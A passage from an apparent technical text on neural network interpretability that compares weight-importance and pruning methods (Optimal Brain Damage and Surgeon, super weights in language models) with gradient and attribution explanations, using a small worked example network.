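Dividing each G_i by their total turns the scores into percentages. Like a saliency map, the algorithm discards the direction of an input's effect, as *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* points out. Olden's connection-weight method keeps the signs:

O_i = the sum over j of w_ji × v_j

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested connection weights, Garson's algorithm and other methods on simulated data, for which they knew the true importance of each input. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm did worst, although ecologists used it more than any other method. It is still used, for example in *Modeling the relationship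 between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality*.

*Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* explains that Olden's score is exact when the hidden units are linear, because it then equals the input's coefficient. With nonlinear units, it can fail completely. For example, a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and output ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 0.5) computes min(x, 0.5). The products of the weights along its two paths are 1 and -1, so the score is zero even though the output depends on x. Garson's algorithm would give x a positive score here, but it would also give x a positive score for ReLU(x) - ReLU(x), which is always zero.

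Both methods also ignore biases. In the small network f = min(1, x1 + x2), they correctly rate the two inputs as equally important. If the hidden unit's bias b were -1 instead of 1, the unit would never be active for inputs between 0 and 1. The output would always be 1, but the scores would not change, so weight sizes alone cannot replace running the network.

### One output or the whole dataset

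Deleting a weight means setting it to zero and keeping it there. The effect depends on the input. In the small network, the weight v from the hidden unit to the output and the weight w1 from x1 to the hidden unit are both -1. At (0.25, 0.25), the hidden unit's value is 0.5 and the output is 0.5. Deleting v raises the output to 1, a change of 0.5. Deleting w1 raises the hidden unit's value to 0.75 and lowers the output to 0.25, a change half as large as the one from deleting v.

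The order reverses over inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Deleting v makes the output 1 everywhere, so the change is the shortfall 1 - x1 - x2 where that is positive and 0 elsewhere. Its mean square is

∫ (1 - s)² × s ds = 1/12

where s = x1 + x2 runs from 0 to 1. Deleting w1 leaves an output of x2, so the change is the smaller of x1 and 1 - x2. Both of these are uniform between 0 and 1, so the probability density of the smaller one, m, is 2(1 - m), and the mean square is

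∫ m² × 2(1 - m) dm = 1/6

Deleting v has no effect in the half of cases where the output is already at its cap, while deleting w1 changes the output in almost every case.

As with inputs, the choice between the two comparisons depends on the purpose. Someone making a network smaller needs each weight's average effect, usually on the training loss rather than the output. A weight that helps on some examples and hurts on others may change many outputs but barely affect the average loss.

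### Optimal Brain Damage

*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) proposed a way to find the weights whose removal least harms a network. It defined a weight's saliency as the increase in training loss caused by deleting that weight. Measuring this directly would require a pass through all the training data for every weight, so the paper estimated it from derivatives.

Changing each weight u_i by an amount δu_i changes the loss E by

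δE = the sum of g_i δu_i
+ ½ × the sum of h_ii δu_i²
+ ½ × the sum of h_ij δu_i δu_j, for i different from j
+ higher-order terms

In this Taylor expansion, g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, and h_ii is the second derivative of the loss, or its curvature, with respect to that weight. The mixed derivative h_ij measures how changing one weight alters the slope for another. All these second derivatives form the Hessian matrix, which has about 6.5 million entries for a network of 2,600 weights.

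Le Cun and colleagues made three assumptions to simplify the expansion. Training has reached a minimum of the loss, so every g_i is zero. The cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs, so the mixed terms drop out. The loss is close to a parabola in each weight, so the higher-order terms drop out too. Deleting weight i means δu_i = -u_i, which leaves

s_i = ½ h_ii u_i²

A large weight can therefore have a low saliency if the loss is nearly flat in its direction. A backward pass similar to backpropagation gives every h_ii and takes about as much computation as the gradient. The analyst deletes some low-saliency weights, retrains the network and repeats the process.

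The main test used a network that recognised handwritten digits, with 2,578 adjustable weights and about 9,300 training examples. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first. Random deletion raised it so much that the curve would not fit on the same graph. The sum of the saliencies predicted the actual loss well for about the first 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the weights. After that the loss rose faster than predicted, because the neglected terms had become important. With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues deleted about 60% of the weights with almost no effect on the training or test loss.

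They also used the saliencies to redesign an earlier network with 10,000 weights. A chart of the saliencies showed that large groups of weights were expendable, so they removed the second-to-last layer and halved the number of weights. The squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by 50% on the test data, but the network misclassified fewer test digits. The saliencies measured influence on squared error, which was a poor guide to classification accuracy in this case.

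In the small network, the loss can be half the mean squared difference between the network's output and its original output. The original weights then give a loss of zero, which satisfies the first assumption exactly. Each h_ii is the mean squared derivative of the output with respect to the corresponding weight. The table includes the hidden unit's bias b, which is 1.

| Deleted weight | Change in output at (0.25, 0.25) | Mean squared change | True loss | Optimal Brain Damage |
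|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.5 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| w1 | 0.25 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/24 |
| b | 0.5 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/4 |

The estimate for v is exact because the output is linear in v. The estimate for w1 is half the true value. The derivative with respect to w1 is zero wherever the hidden unit is inactive, so the estimate includes only the inputs for which the unit was already active. Deleting w1 also switches the unit on for the other inputs, which account for the missing half.

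The estimate for b is six times too high. A small cut in b lowers the hidden unit's value by the same amount for every input where the unit is active, and the formula extrapolates this to b = 0. But the ReLU keeps the unit's value from falling below zero, which limits the effect of setting b to zero.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Deleting a weight increases the error less if the other weights are adjusted to compensate. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, worked out the best adjustment under the quadratic approximation. They kept the whole Hessian H, including the mixed terms, and called the method Optimal Brain Surgeon.

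The problem is to choose the changes δw that minimise ½ δwᵀHδw, on the condition that the change in weight q is -w_q. Adding the condition with a multiplier λ gives

½ δwᵀHδw + λ(δw_q + w_q)

Setting the derivatives with respect to δw to zero shows that δw is -λ times column q of the inverse matrix H⁻¹. The condition then fixes λ as w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq, so

δw = -(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × column q of H⁻¹

L_q = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

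The first line gives the new values of all the weights, and the second gives the predicted rise in loss. If H is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/h_qq and the second line reduces to the Optimal Brain Damage formula.

For example, suppose an analyst deletes v from the small network and adjusts only the output's bias, c. The Hessian for v and c has 1/12 and 1 on its diagonal and 1/6 off it. The entry for v on the diagonal of its inverse is 18, so the predicted loss is 1/36, a third less than the 1/24 without adjustment. The formula also changes c from 1 to 5/6, which is the original network's average output and therefore the best constant output once the hidden unit has no effect.

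Hassibi and Stork compared three methods on a network with nine weights that computes XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. After one training run, each method chose a different weight to delete. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon still computed XOR perfectly, and retraining could not fix the other two. Over several training runs, Optimal Brain Surgeon always chose the correct weight, while the other methods did so only sometimes.

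On three small benchmark tasks, the MONK's problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon reduced networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. Hassibi and Stork suggest that researchers could recover the logical rules behind the data from networks this small. They also cut a network for pronouncing English text from 5,546 weights to 1,560, with one round of retraining, and its test error fell by about 11%.

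These results show that the method works, but they are weak evidence that it beats Optimal Brain Damage in general, because the two were compared only on the XOR network. Hassibi and Stork's stronger argument is that the mixed terms were large in every network they examined. However, the full Hessian is much harder to handle. Their method builds the inverse in a single pass through the training data, but the matrix has n² entries for n weights, or about 5 × 10^19 for a language model with 7 billion weights.

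The quadratic approximation can also fail badly when all the weights are free to move. Doubling w1, w2 and b in the small network and halving v leaves the output unchanged, because a ReLU unit's value doubles when all its incoming weights and its bias double. Tiny steps along this path therefore do not change the loss. Optimal Brain Surgeon extends those steps in a straight line until v reaches zero, and predicts that deleting v will not increase the loss if w1, w2 and b double. But once v is zero the output is constant, so the loss cannot be less than 1/36. Hassibi and Stork add a small penalty on large changes to the weights, which discourages such jumps but does not correct the approximation.

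### Changing many weights at once

Deleting several weights together rarely raises the error by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. In the small network, deleting v raises the error by 1/24 and deleting w1 raises it by 1/12, but deleting both raises it by only 1/24, because w1 acts through v and has no effect without it. Deleting w1 and w2 together makes the output zero everywhere and raises the error by 3/8, more than twice the sum of their separate increases, because when only one of them is deleted, the other partly compensates.

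Adding random noise to all the weights is a simple way to study joint changes. Suppose every weight changes by an independent random percentage with mean zero and standard deviation r. The mixed terms of the Taylor expansion then average to zero, and for small r the expected rise in loss is r² times the sum of the Optimal Brain Damage saliencies. In the small network the saliencies add up to 7/8, so 10% noise raises the expected loss by about 0.009. An engineer can use this figure to decide how precisely to store the weights, but it cannot be used to tell which weights matter.

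Noise on the weights may also be a poor way to learn how a network organises its data. Ren, Luo and Li (2026) object in *APEX* that changing the weights changes the model under study. They took one class of photographs, gave half of them the label of a second class, and removed the second class's own photographs. A network trained on these labels has no real basis for telling the two classes apart. As they added more noise to the values of its hidden units, its predictions moved steadily from the first class to the second. Noise on the weights or the inputs produced no such consistent shift. This favours noise on the hidden units for studying how a network organises its data, but the objection has little force against measuring how much the output depends on a weight, which requires considering a different value for that weight.

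Ochnio and de Angelis (2025), in *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models*, use ranges instead of random noise. Interval arithmetic calculates with whole ranges at once, so adding a number between 1 and 2 to a number between 3 and 5 gives a number between 4 and 7. The analyst gives every weight a range and computes the resulting range of outputs. The next step is to split one weight's range into N equal pieces and recompute the output range for each piece, with the other weights still free. The index for weight i is

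S_i = 1 - (average width of the output range over the pieces) / (width of the full output range)

The index resembles a first-order Sobol index but uses width in place of variance. If v and w1 each vary by up to 1 in either direction and the rest stay fixed, the output of the small network at (0.25, 0.25) ranges from -0.5 to 1. With very narrow pieces, the index is 2/3 for v and 1/3 for w1, the same ratio that deletion gives at that input.

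Ochnio and de Angelis tested a network with five hidden units and 16 weights and biases, which approximates a cubic function of one input, t. They varied every weight by up to 1 in either direction, split each range into 50 pieces and repeated the analysis at 31 values of t. The bias of the second hidden unit had the highest index, 0.54 at t = 0. The weight into the fifth unit reached 0.44 at t = 4, and the weight into the first unit reached 0.35 at t = -2. These units produce the steep ends of the cubic. Total Sobol indices ranked the same three parameters highest, at 0.87, 0.79 and 0.68, but took about 600 seconds to compute instead of 300. When they added a unit that never activates in the tested range, both methods correctly gave its weights an index of zero.

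The ranking depends on the chosen ranges, as in the investment example. Weights from the hidden units to the output scored low partly because most had a magnitude of 5 or 13, so a change of 1 was relatively small.

The method is also less scalable than Ochnio and de Angelis suggest. Interval arithmetic exaggerates the output range when the same quantity appears twice in a formula. Trained networks avoid this problem only when they have one hidden layer, not at any depth, as they argue. In a deeper network, one unit can feed two others whose outputs later cancel. For example, if h lies between 0 and 1, h - h is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from -1 to 1. Sampling the ranges instead does not solve the problem, because in their test it assigned substantial indices to weights that had no effect.

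### Are large weights the important ones?

Deleting the smallest weights first is still common. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption behind this. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, not a unit. They ranked the weights of three image classifiers (LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) by absolute value and divided the ranking into tenths.

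Chen and colleagues first deleted weights one at a time and ranked them by the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, only slightly more than 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the most important tenth. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%, so size is still a weak guide to importance. The low figure may also come from the test itself. With about 6,000 test images, accuracy can take only about 6,000 values, while ResNet-18 has some 11 million weights, so most weights must tie and their order is arbitrary. They accept that the ranking is noisy for large networks and most reliable for the small LeNet-5.

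The second experiment changed a tenth of the weights at a time. The paper describes three strategies: setting the weights to zero, adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and multiplying or dividing by a fixed factor. The table gives the drop in accuracy for the second and third strategies with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Operation | Largest tenth | Second tenth | Smallest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
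| Add | 45.2 | 14.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Subtract | 38.4 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Multiply | 74.4 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Divide | 79.3 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

Chen and colleagues call these figures percentage points, but the figures are probably percentages of the original accuracy. On Mini-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 100 classes, they report a drop of 72.4 for a network that started at only about 40% accuracy.

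Multiplying and dividing change large weights the most, so the results in those rows partly reflect the design of the test. Adding and subtracting change every weight equally, and changing the largest tenth still did by far the most damage in this network. The exception was on Mini-ImageNet, where subtracting from the largest tenth lowered ResNet-18's performance by 15.7, while subtracting from each of three groups of smaller weights lowered it by 21.4. Chen and colleagues treat the effects of small weights as only suggestive because they ran no significance tests.

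In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues held each tenth of the weights at zero while they retrained the rest of the network for 20 rounds. The networks recovered from the loss of any tenth except the one with the largest weights. Without that tenth, both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, while LeNet-5 did worse than before but better than guessing. When the researchers divided that tenth more finely, they found that the permanent damage to the ResNets came almost entirely from a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights.

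They conclude that a few very large weights are irreplaceable, but the batch normalisation in ResNets may be a simpler explanation. It multiplies each channel of a layer by its own scaling factor. These factors usually start at 1 and are far larger than ordinary weights. They make up about 0.04% of the weights in ResNet-18 and 0.11% in ResNet-50, and LeNet-5 has none. If the ranking included them, deleting the top 0.1% would have shut off most or all of the channels, and retraining could not have reopened them. The damage would then come from where these weights are in the network rather than from their size.

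### Single weights that break a language model

Some language models depend heavily on a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found such a weight in Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. They measured the damage from removing it partly by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better.

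| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the one weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Some of the 7,000 were larger than the critical weight, so Yu and colleagues could not have identified it by its size. They found it by its effect on the values inside the model. In one early layer, the input and output of a particular weight matrix each contain a single enormous value. Each output value is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, so the weight connecting the two enormous values must account for most of the enormous output. This search takes one pass through the model with one piece of text. The other models in which they found such "super weights" had one to six each.

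Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletions in five models at the positions Yu and colleagues had identified, and all five collapsed. Deleting two weights from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to 47,951. They also deleted the largest weights from the same type of matrix in five other models and saw no effect, although Qwen2.5's largest weights were bigger than OLMo-1B's. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but they did not search those other five models for enormous internal values, so they may have deleted the wrong weights.

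*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) gives better evidence that some models lack super weights. Wesel tested four mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. All four had enormous internal values, but Qwen3-MoE was the only one that could no longer write coherent text after the corresponding weights were deleted. Its three critical weights were inside the same experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already found to be indispensable. Wesel suggests that training usually prevents any one weight from becoming critical by spreading work across experts, and that Qwen3-MoE's training balanced the work more loosely. He did not test this because it would require training large models from scratch.

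The size of the damage depends on which output the researcher measures. Qwen3-MoE still scored above chance on multiple-choice questions when its written answers were nonsense. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy on easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. These tests only require the model to give the correct option a higher probability than the few alternatives, even if it would never write any of them.

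### Dependence and computation

A deletion score measures how much a network's behaviour depends on a weight, but two weights with different roles can have the same score. In the small network, b sets the input total at which the output reaches its cap, and v sets how steeply the output falls below that total. Deleting either one makes the output 1 for every input, so no deletion test can distinguish them. Smaller changes can. Raising b to 1.1 lowers the output by 0.1 wherever the inputs add up to less than 1, while changing v to -1.1 lowers it by 10% of the gap between the original output and 1.

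Yu and colleagues needed further experiments to learn what the super weight in Llama-7B does. It helps to create one of the enormous internal values, which skip connections then carry unchanged through the later layers. When they deleted the weight but restored that value, the model regained only about 42% of its lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. They also compared the model's predictions with and without the weight. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 prompts, deleting the weight doubled the average probability of "the" and raised that of a comma about tenfold. The weight therefore helps to lower the probabilities of common words and punctuation, though it remains unclear why this depends on a single weight.

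A high score also doesn't mean that adjusting a weight is a good way to change the model's behaviour. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix raised it to 64.2%, though they ran the experiment with random weights only once. They also selected the first set by size, and only two of OLMo-1B's weights are known super weights, so the result mostly concerns large weights rather than critical ones.

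When deleting a single weight ruins a model, other weights may still be able to compensate for the loss. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting one super weight from OLMo-1B, then training a small correction to a single row of a weight matrix. This recovered about 93% of the lost performance. Training found a different solution, spread over the rest of the row, instead of restoring the missing weight.

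## Why sensitivity explains changes in the output, not the output itself

Changing a pixel or a weight shows how the output would have differed. It is less clear that this explains the output the network actually gave, and Montavon and colleagues argue that it does not. Their argument concerns squared derivatives and runs as follows:

1. Sensitivity analysis gives each input the score R_i = (∂f/∂x_i)².
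2. These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient.
3. The length of the gradient measures how steeply the output changes around x, which is a different quantity from the output f(x).
4. A set of scores explains the quantity that it adds up to.

The scores therefore explain changes in the output, not its value. For a network that detects cars, we can use them to answer "what makes this image more/less a car?" but not the more basic question "what makes this image a car?"

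Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) had made the same point in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, noting that in a network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic, the squared length of the gradient is not directly related to the amount of evidence for a topic. The score for "medicine" can be high where small changes to the input barely affect it, and low where they affect it strongly.

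Step 1 is a definition, step 2 is arithmetic and step 3 is hard to dispute. Montavon and colleagues do not state step 4, but they rely on it when they call the scores a decomposition of the variation. Step 4 is open to doubt, since a doctor can explain a fever by naming an infection without dividing the patient's temperature into shares. However, there is a way to reach the conclusion without it.

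### The rooster and the flowers

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers, which a classifier correctly labels "rooster". Changing the flower pixels to reveal more of the bird would probably raise the rooster score, so a sensitivity map would mark the flowers. But the classifier bases its decision on the bird's red comb and wattle, and the flowers are not evidence of a rooster.

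The example clearly distinguishes the two questions, but it is weaker as a prediction about gradients. Revealing hidden feathers would take a large, coordinated change to many pixels, while a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to each pixel separately. Samek and colleagues reason about what the map would show but do not report measuring it. The comb would probably score highly too, because altering it would make the bird harder to recognise. A map of absolute values would then mark both the comb and the flowers without showing that the comb supports the label and the flowers count against it.

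### A proof with the small network

The small network f = min(1, x1 + x2) gives exact numbers. Its gradient is (1, 1) at A and (0, 0) at B.

| | A = (0.9, 0.05) | B = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.95 | 1 |
| Sum of squared derivatives | 2 | 0 |
| Output after adding 100 | 100.95 | 101 |
| Sum of squared derivatives after adding 100 | 2 | 0 |

The output is slightly higher at B than at A, but the sum of the scores falls from 2 to 0. Raising the output's bias c from 1 to 101 adds 100 to every output but leaves every score unchanged, because the derivative of a constant is zero. The scores therefore don't determine the output, so they cannot account for its size. This holds for signed, absolute and squared derivatives, and it doesn't assume anything about what the scores should add up to.

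An analyst could rescale the scores to add up to the output. At A this would give each input 0.475, although removing x1 lowers the output by 0.9 and removing x2 lowers it by only 0.05. At B there would be nothing to rescale. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues point out in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) that rescaling can make any method formally pass this test, but that the new scores are unlikely to reflect what each input contributed.

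Letzgus and colleagues study networks that predict quantities such as prices and energies, where units matter. Suppose a network predicts the price of a house in euros from its floor area and age. The squared derivative is in (€/m²)² for floor area and (€/year)² for age, so the two cannot be added together, let alone add up to a price. Scores that do add up to the price are amounts of money that a buyer or seller can use.

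### Variance shares and weight scores

Montavon and colleagues wrote about derivatives at a single input, but global measures are also unaffected by an added constant. Adding 100 to every output of the small network raises the mean by 100 too, so the variance and Sobol indices stay the same.

Sobol indices are calculated from terms that add up to the output. Adding 100 to the output changes only one of these terms, the mean. The indices don't preserve the output's value because they leave out the mean, then square and average the other terms.

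Sobol indices also miss the contribution of an input that never varies. Suppose x1 is 0.9 in every case, while x2 is still uniform between 0 and 1. The index of x1 is zero, and x2 accounts for all the variance. But the average output is 0.995, and setting x1 to zero would reduce it to 0.5. The same problem arose with the investors who had all put about the same amount into one investment. Averaged derivatives do reflect the influence of x1. The mean squared derivative is 0.1 for both inputs, because it measures how the output would respond if x1 changed, even though x1 never changes in the data.

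But averaged derivatives still do not add up to a prediction. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) calls it critical to distinguish the derivatives engineers use to screen a model's inputs from scores that account for a whole prediction.

The saliency of a weight explains the output even less, because it is not a share of any total. In the small network, deleting the output's bias c raises the loss by 1/2, and the true increases for all five weights, each deleted alone, add up to 3/4. That sum matches neither the original network's loss, which is 0, nor the loss after deleting all five weights together, which is 3/8.

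Adding 100 to every output and every target in the training data leaves the errors unchanged, so the saliencies of v, b, w1 and w2 stay the same. But if the network stores the extra 100 in c, the saliency of c rises from 0.5 to 5,100.5. This score reflects the constant only because deleting c removes the constant itself.

### Whether any method explains the value itself

Montavon and colleagues contrast explaining a variation with explaining a value. One objection is that every explanation of a value also explains a difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe that when people blame a result on a cause, they implicitly compare that result with what would have happened without the cause. Their method, integrated gradients, gives contributions that add up to the output at the actual input minus the output at a baseline. Higgs and colleagues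 generalize this, stating that any division of a prediction among its inputs explains how the prediction differs from the one at some reference input. On this view, the question "what makes this image a car?" is incomplete until someone specifies the alternative.

The choice of reference can change the explanation. Letzgus and colleagues give the example of an auction in which two bidders offer 1,100 and 900 and the item sells for the higher bid. Compared with a price of zero, each bidder deserves roughly half the credit (the Shapley values are 650 and 450), since either bid alone would have raised the price far above zero. But if the seller thinks the item is worth 1,000 and will not accept less, they want to know why the price was 1,100 and not 1,000, and only the higher bidder contributed to that difference.

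Higgs and colleagues describe a similar case from climate science, in which a network predicts the average global temperature from a map of temperatures. With zero as the baseline, the scores explain why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and they highlight the tropics and subtropics. When the baseline is the average for 1850 to 1880, the scores explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period and highlight land and the mid-latitude oceans.

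The alternatives that Montavon and Samek favour also rely on comparison with a reference. Taylor decomposition starts from a reference input at which the output is zero, and Samek and colleagues write that relevance propagation explains a prediction relative to "the state of maximum uncertainty". When the output at the reference is zero, the difference from the reference equals the output, so the comparison is easy to overlook.

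The small network's output is zero at the baseline (0, 0), so contributions relative to that baseline add up to the output itself, 0.95 at A and 1 at B. Adding 100 to the output raises it to 100.95 and 101, but the contributions still add up to 0.95 and 1. Relevance propagation doesn't explain an added constant either. Letzgus and colleagues note that shifting the final layer's bias leaves the method's explanation essentially the same, apart from an unexplained term.

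The objection about the added constant therefore applies to contributions as much as to sensitivity scores. A constant does not belong to any input, so this is not a defect in either. The two measures differ in the size of the change they explain. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines a saliency map as a counterfactual explanation for infinitesimal changes to each pixel. Contributions explain a finite change, such as the rise in the small network's output from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and B. The derivatives at B are zero, so they do not reflect this rise.

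Sundararajan and colleagues require that a feature receive a nonzero score if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Confusingly, they call this condition "sensitivity", although plain gradients violate it when the output is saturated. Shrikumar and colleagues likewise see the lack of a reference as a limitation of gradients, which describe the output's behavior at one point rather than over a range.

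The objection refutes the claim that other methods explain the value itself. It is more accurate to say that gradients explain tiny differences in the output and contributions explain large ones. But people who ask why an image counts as a car usually want a large difference explained, and gradients still don't do that.

### Multiplying derivatives by inputs

In a linear function without a constant term, the products of each derivative and its input add up to the output, as they did for the investor's capital. A defender of derivatives could therefore also argue that they explain the output itself, as long as the analyst uses the inputs too.

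Montavon and colleagues show that this extends to ReLU networks without biases. Multiplying every input of such a network by a positive number t multiplies every unit's value by t, and so the output too:

f(t x) = t f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to t and then setting t = 1 gives

the sum of x_i × ∂f/∂x_i = f(x)

Most networks do have biases, which add another sum to the right amount:

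f(x) = the sum of x_i × ∂f/∂x_i + the sum of b_k × ∂f/∂b_k

where b_k are the biases of all the units. In the small network at A, the products for the inputs are 0.9 and 0.05, which add up to exactly 0.95. Both biases are 1, but the hidden unit's bias has a derivative of -1 and the output's bias has a derivative of 1, so they cancel. At B, the products for both inputs are zero, and so is the hidden unit's derivative. The output's bias supplies the entire output of 1. The same formula therefore explains everything in terms of the inputs at A and nothing at B.

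Biases can also make the products jump. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU unit with one input and a bias of -10. When the input is just below 10, the output and the product are both zero. When it is just above 10, the output is still almost zero, but the formula assigns slightly more than 10 to the input and -10 to the bias. These scores add up to the output, but a tiny change in the input has moved its score from 0 to about 10.

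Squared scores cannot recover the output's value, even without biases, because squaring discards the sign of each derivative. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) uses the function f = x1 - x2 at the input (1, -1), where the output is 2. Multiplying the derivatives, 1 and -1, by the inputs gives 1 and 1, which add up to 2. Multiplying the squared derivatives by the inputs gives 1 and -1, which add up to zero.

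When multiplying the derivative by the input works, it produces a different kind of score from the derivative alone. Letzgus and colleagues observe that a linear model has the same derivatives for every case, so they cannot explain why one case received a higher prediction than another. That difference comes from the inputs. A derivative measures only how the model's output responds to a feature. Montavon and colleagues describe the product as treating a feature as relevant if it is present in the data and the model's output responds to it.

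The two kinds of score can be almost unrelated. In the network that Higgs and colleagues trained on the Lorenz-63 equations, the correlations between derivatives and scores of the input-times-derivative type were between -0.08 and 0.02. They were probably this low partly because multiplying by a negative input reverses the sign, but they still reached only 0.35 when Higgs and colleagues ignored the signs.

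### When the change is what matters

The best argument for sensitivity analysis is that people often want to know what would change a result. For example, a developer who asks why the classifier isn't more confident about the rooster should look at the flowers.

Schönhof, Werner and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, studied networks that estimate from a three-dimensional model how easily a machine could grip, orient or separate a manufactured part. They repeat the criticism that sensitivity maps only mark what would make an object more or less like the target class. But they also hope their tools will help designers improve parts for automated assembly. Those designers need to know which changes would make a part easier to grip, so the supposed limitation is close to what they want.

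People affected by automated decisions often have a similar interest. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian woman. An automated credit assessment had found her unable to afford a mobile phone contract of €10 a month, even though the company that assessed her had given her a score that suggested very good credit. The court said that it could be appropriate to tell a person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. It also required a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for the person to understand which data the company had used and how. Information about possible changes would therefore meet only part of the requirement.

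Scores that add up to the output can be poor guides to how the output changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied methods with two properties in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). The scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline, and when features do not interact, each feature's score depends only on that feature's part of the function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used Shapley method, both have these properties.

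Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who sees only the scores and must decide whether raising a feature would increase or decrease the output near the given input. They prove that for models as flexible as neural networks, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

Let f be a function of one input that rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1. At x = 0.75 the output is 0.5, so with x = 0 as the baseline, any method whose scores add up to the difference in output from the baseline must give x a score of 0.5. The function g(x) = (2/3)x has the same output and the same score at that point. The derivatives there, -2 for f and 2/3 for g, show that raising x slightly lowers the output of f and raises the output of g.

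The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that these methods usually fail. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, including in experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets. The methods work for linear models, which are not flexible enough for the proof to apply.

With several inputs, using contributions to choose changes can also lead to the wrong combination. In the El Niño paper's example, f = x1 - x2 at (1, -1), both inputs contribute +1, but raising both equally would leave the output unchanged. The gradient is (1, -1), which correctly indicates that raising x1 and lowering x2 would increase the output. The contributions still correctly account for the output of 2 compared with zero.

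This argument accepts Montavon and colleagues' point that sensitivity scores explain changes, and adds only that changes are often what matters. It also supports using gradients only for small changes, and someone refused a loan may need to make a large one. At A, an applicant who needed an output of 0.98 could reach it by raising x1 by 0.03, but no increase in either input would reach 1.05 because of the cap. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which change is of interest and then running the model many times to test it.

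*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some continuous functions, even a method designed to give such advice cannot always point towards a successful change and also give similar scores to similar people. Suppose that an application succeeds if a number x is below 0 or above 1, and that applicants can change x by up to 0.6. Someone at 0.3 can succeed only by lowering x, and someone at 0.7 only by raising it. A score that varies smoothly between them must pass from negative to positive, so someone in between gets a score of zero. That person could succeed by moving in at least one direction, but the score does not indicate which.

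## Methods that divide up the output value

These methods explain an output by taking its difference from the output at a baseline input and dividing that difference among the inputs. The best known are gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients. Each multiplies a measure of how strongly the output responds to an input by that input's value, or by its difference from the baseline. They differ mainly in where they measure the response.

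### Gradient times input

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a function by the flat plane that touches it at a chosen point. Expanding f around the actual input x and following the plane back to zero gives

f(0) ≈ f(x) - the sum of x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

f(x) - f(0) ≈ the sum of x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

The second line rearranges the first. Each term in its sum is an input's contribution relative to a baseline of zero, and one backward pass computes them all.

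In the small network f = min(1, x1 + x2), these are the same products as before. At A they are (0.9, 0.05), which add up to the output because the network is linear between (0, 0) and A. At B = (1, 1) they are (0, 0), although the output is 1.

Taking the derivatives at the baseline instead doesn't solve the problem. The gradient at (0, 0) is (1, 1), so the contributions at B become (1, 1), which add up to 2. The tangent plane at zero doesn't account for the cap, just as the tangent plane at B doesn't account for the slope below it.

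### Layer-wise relevance propagation

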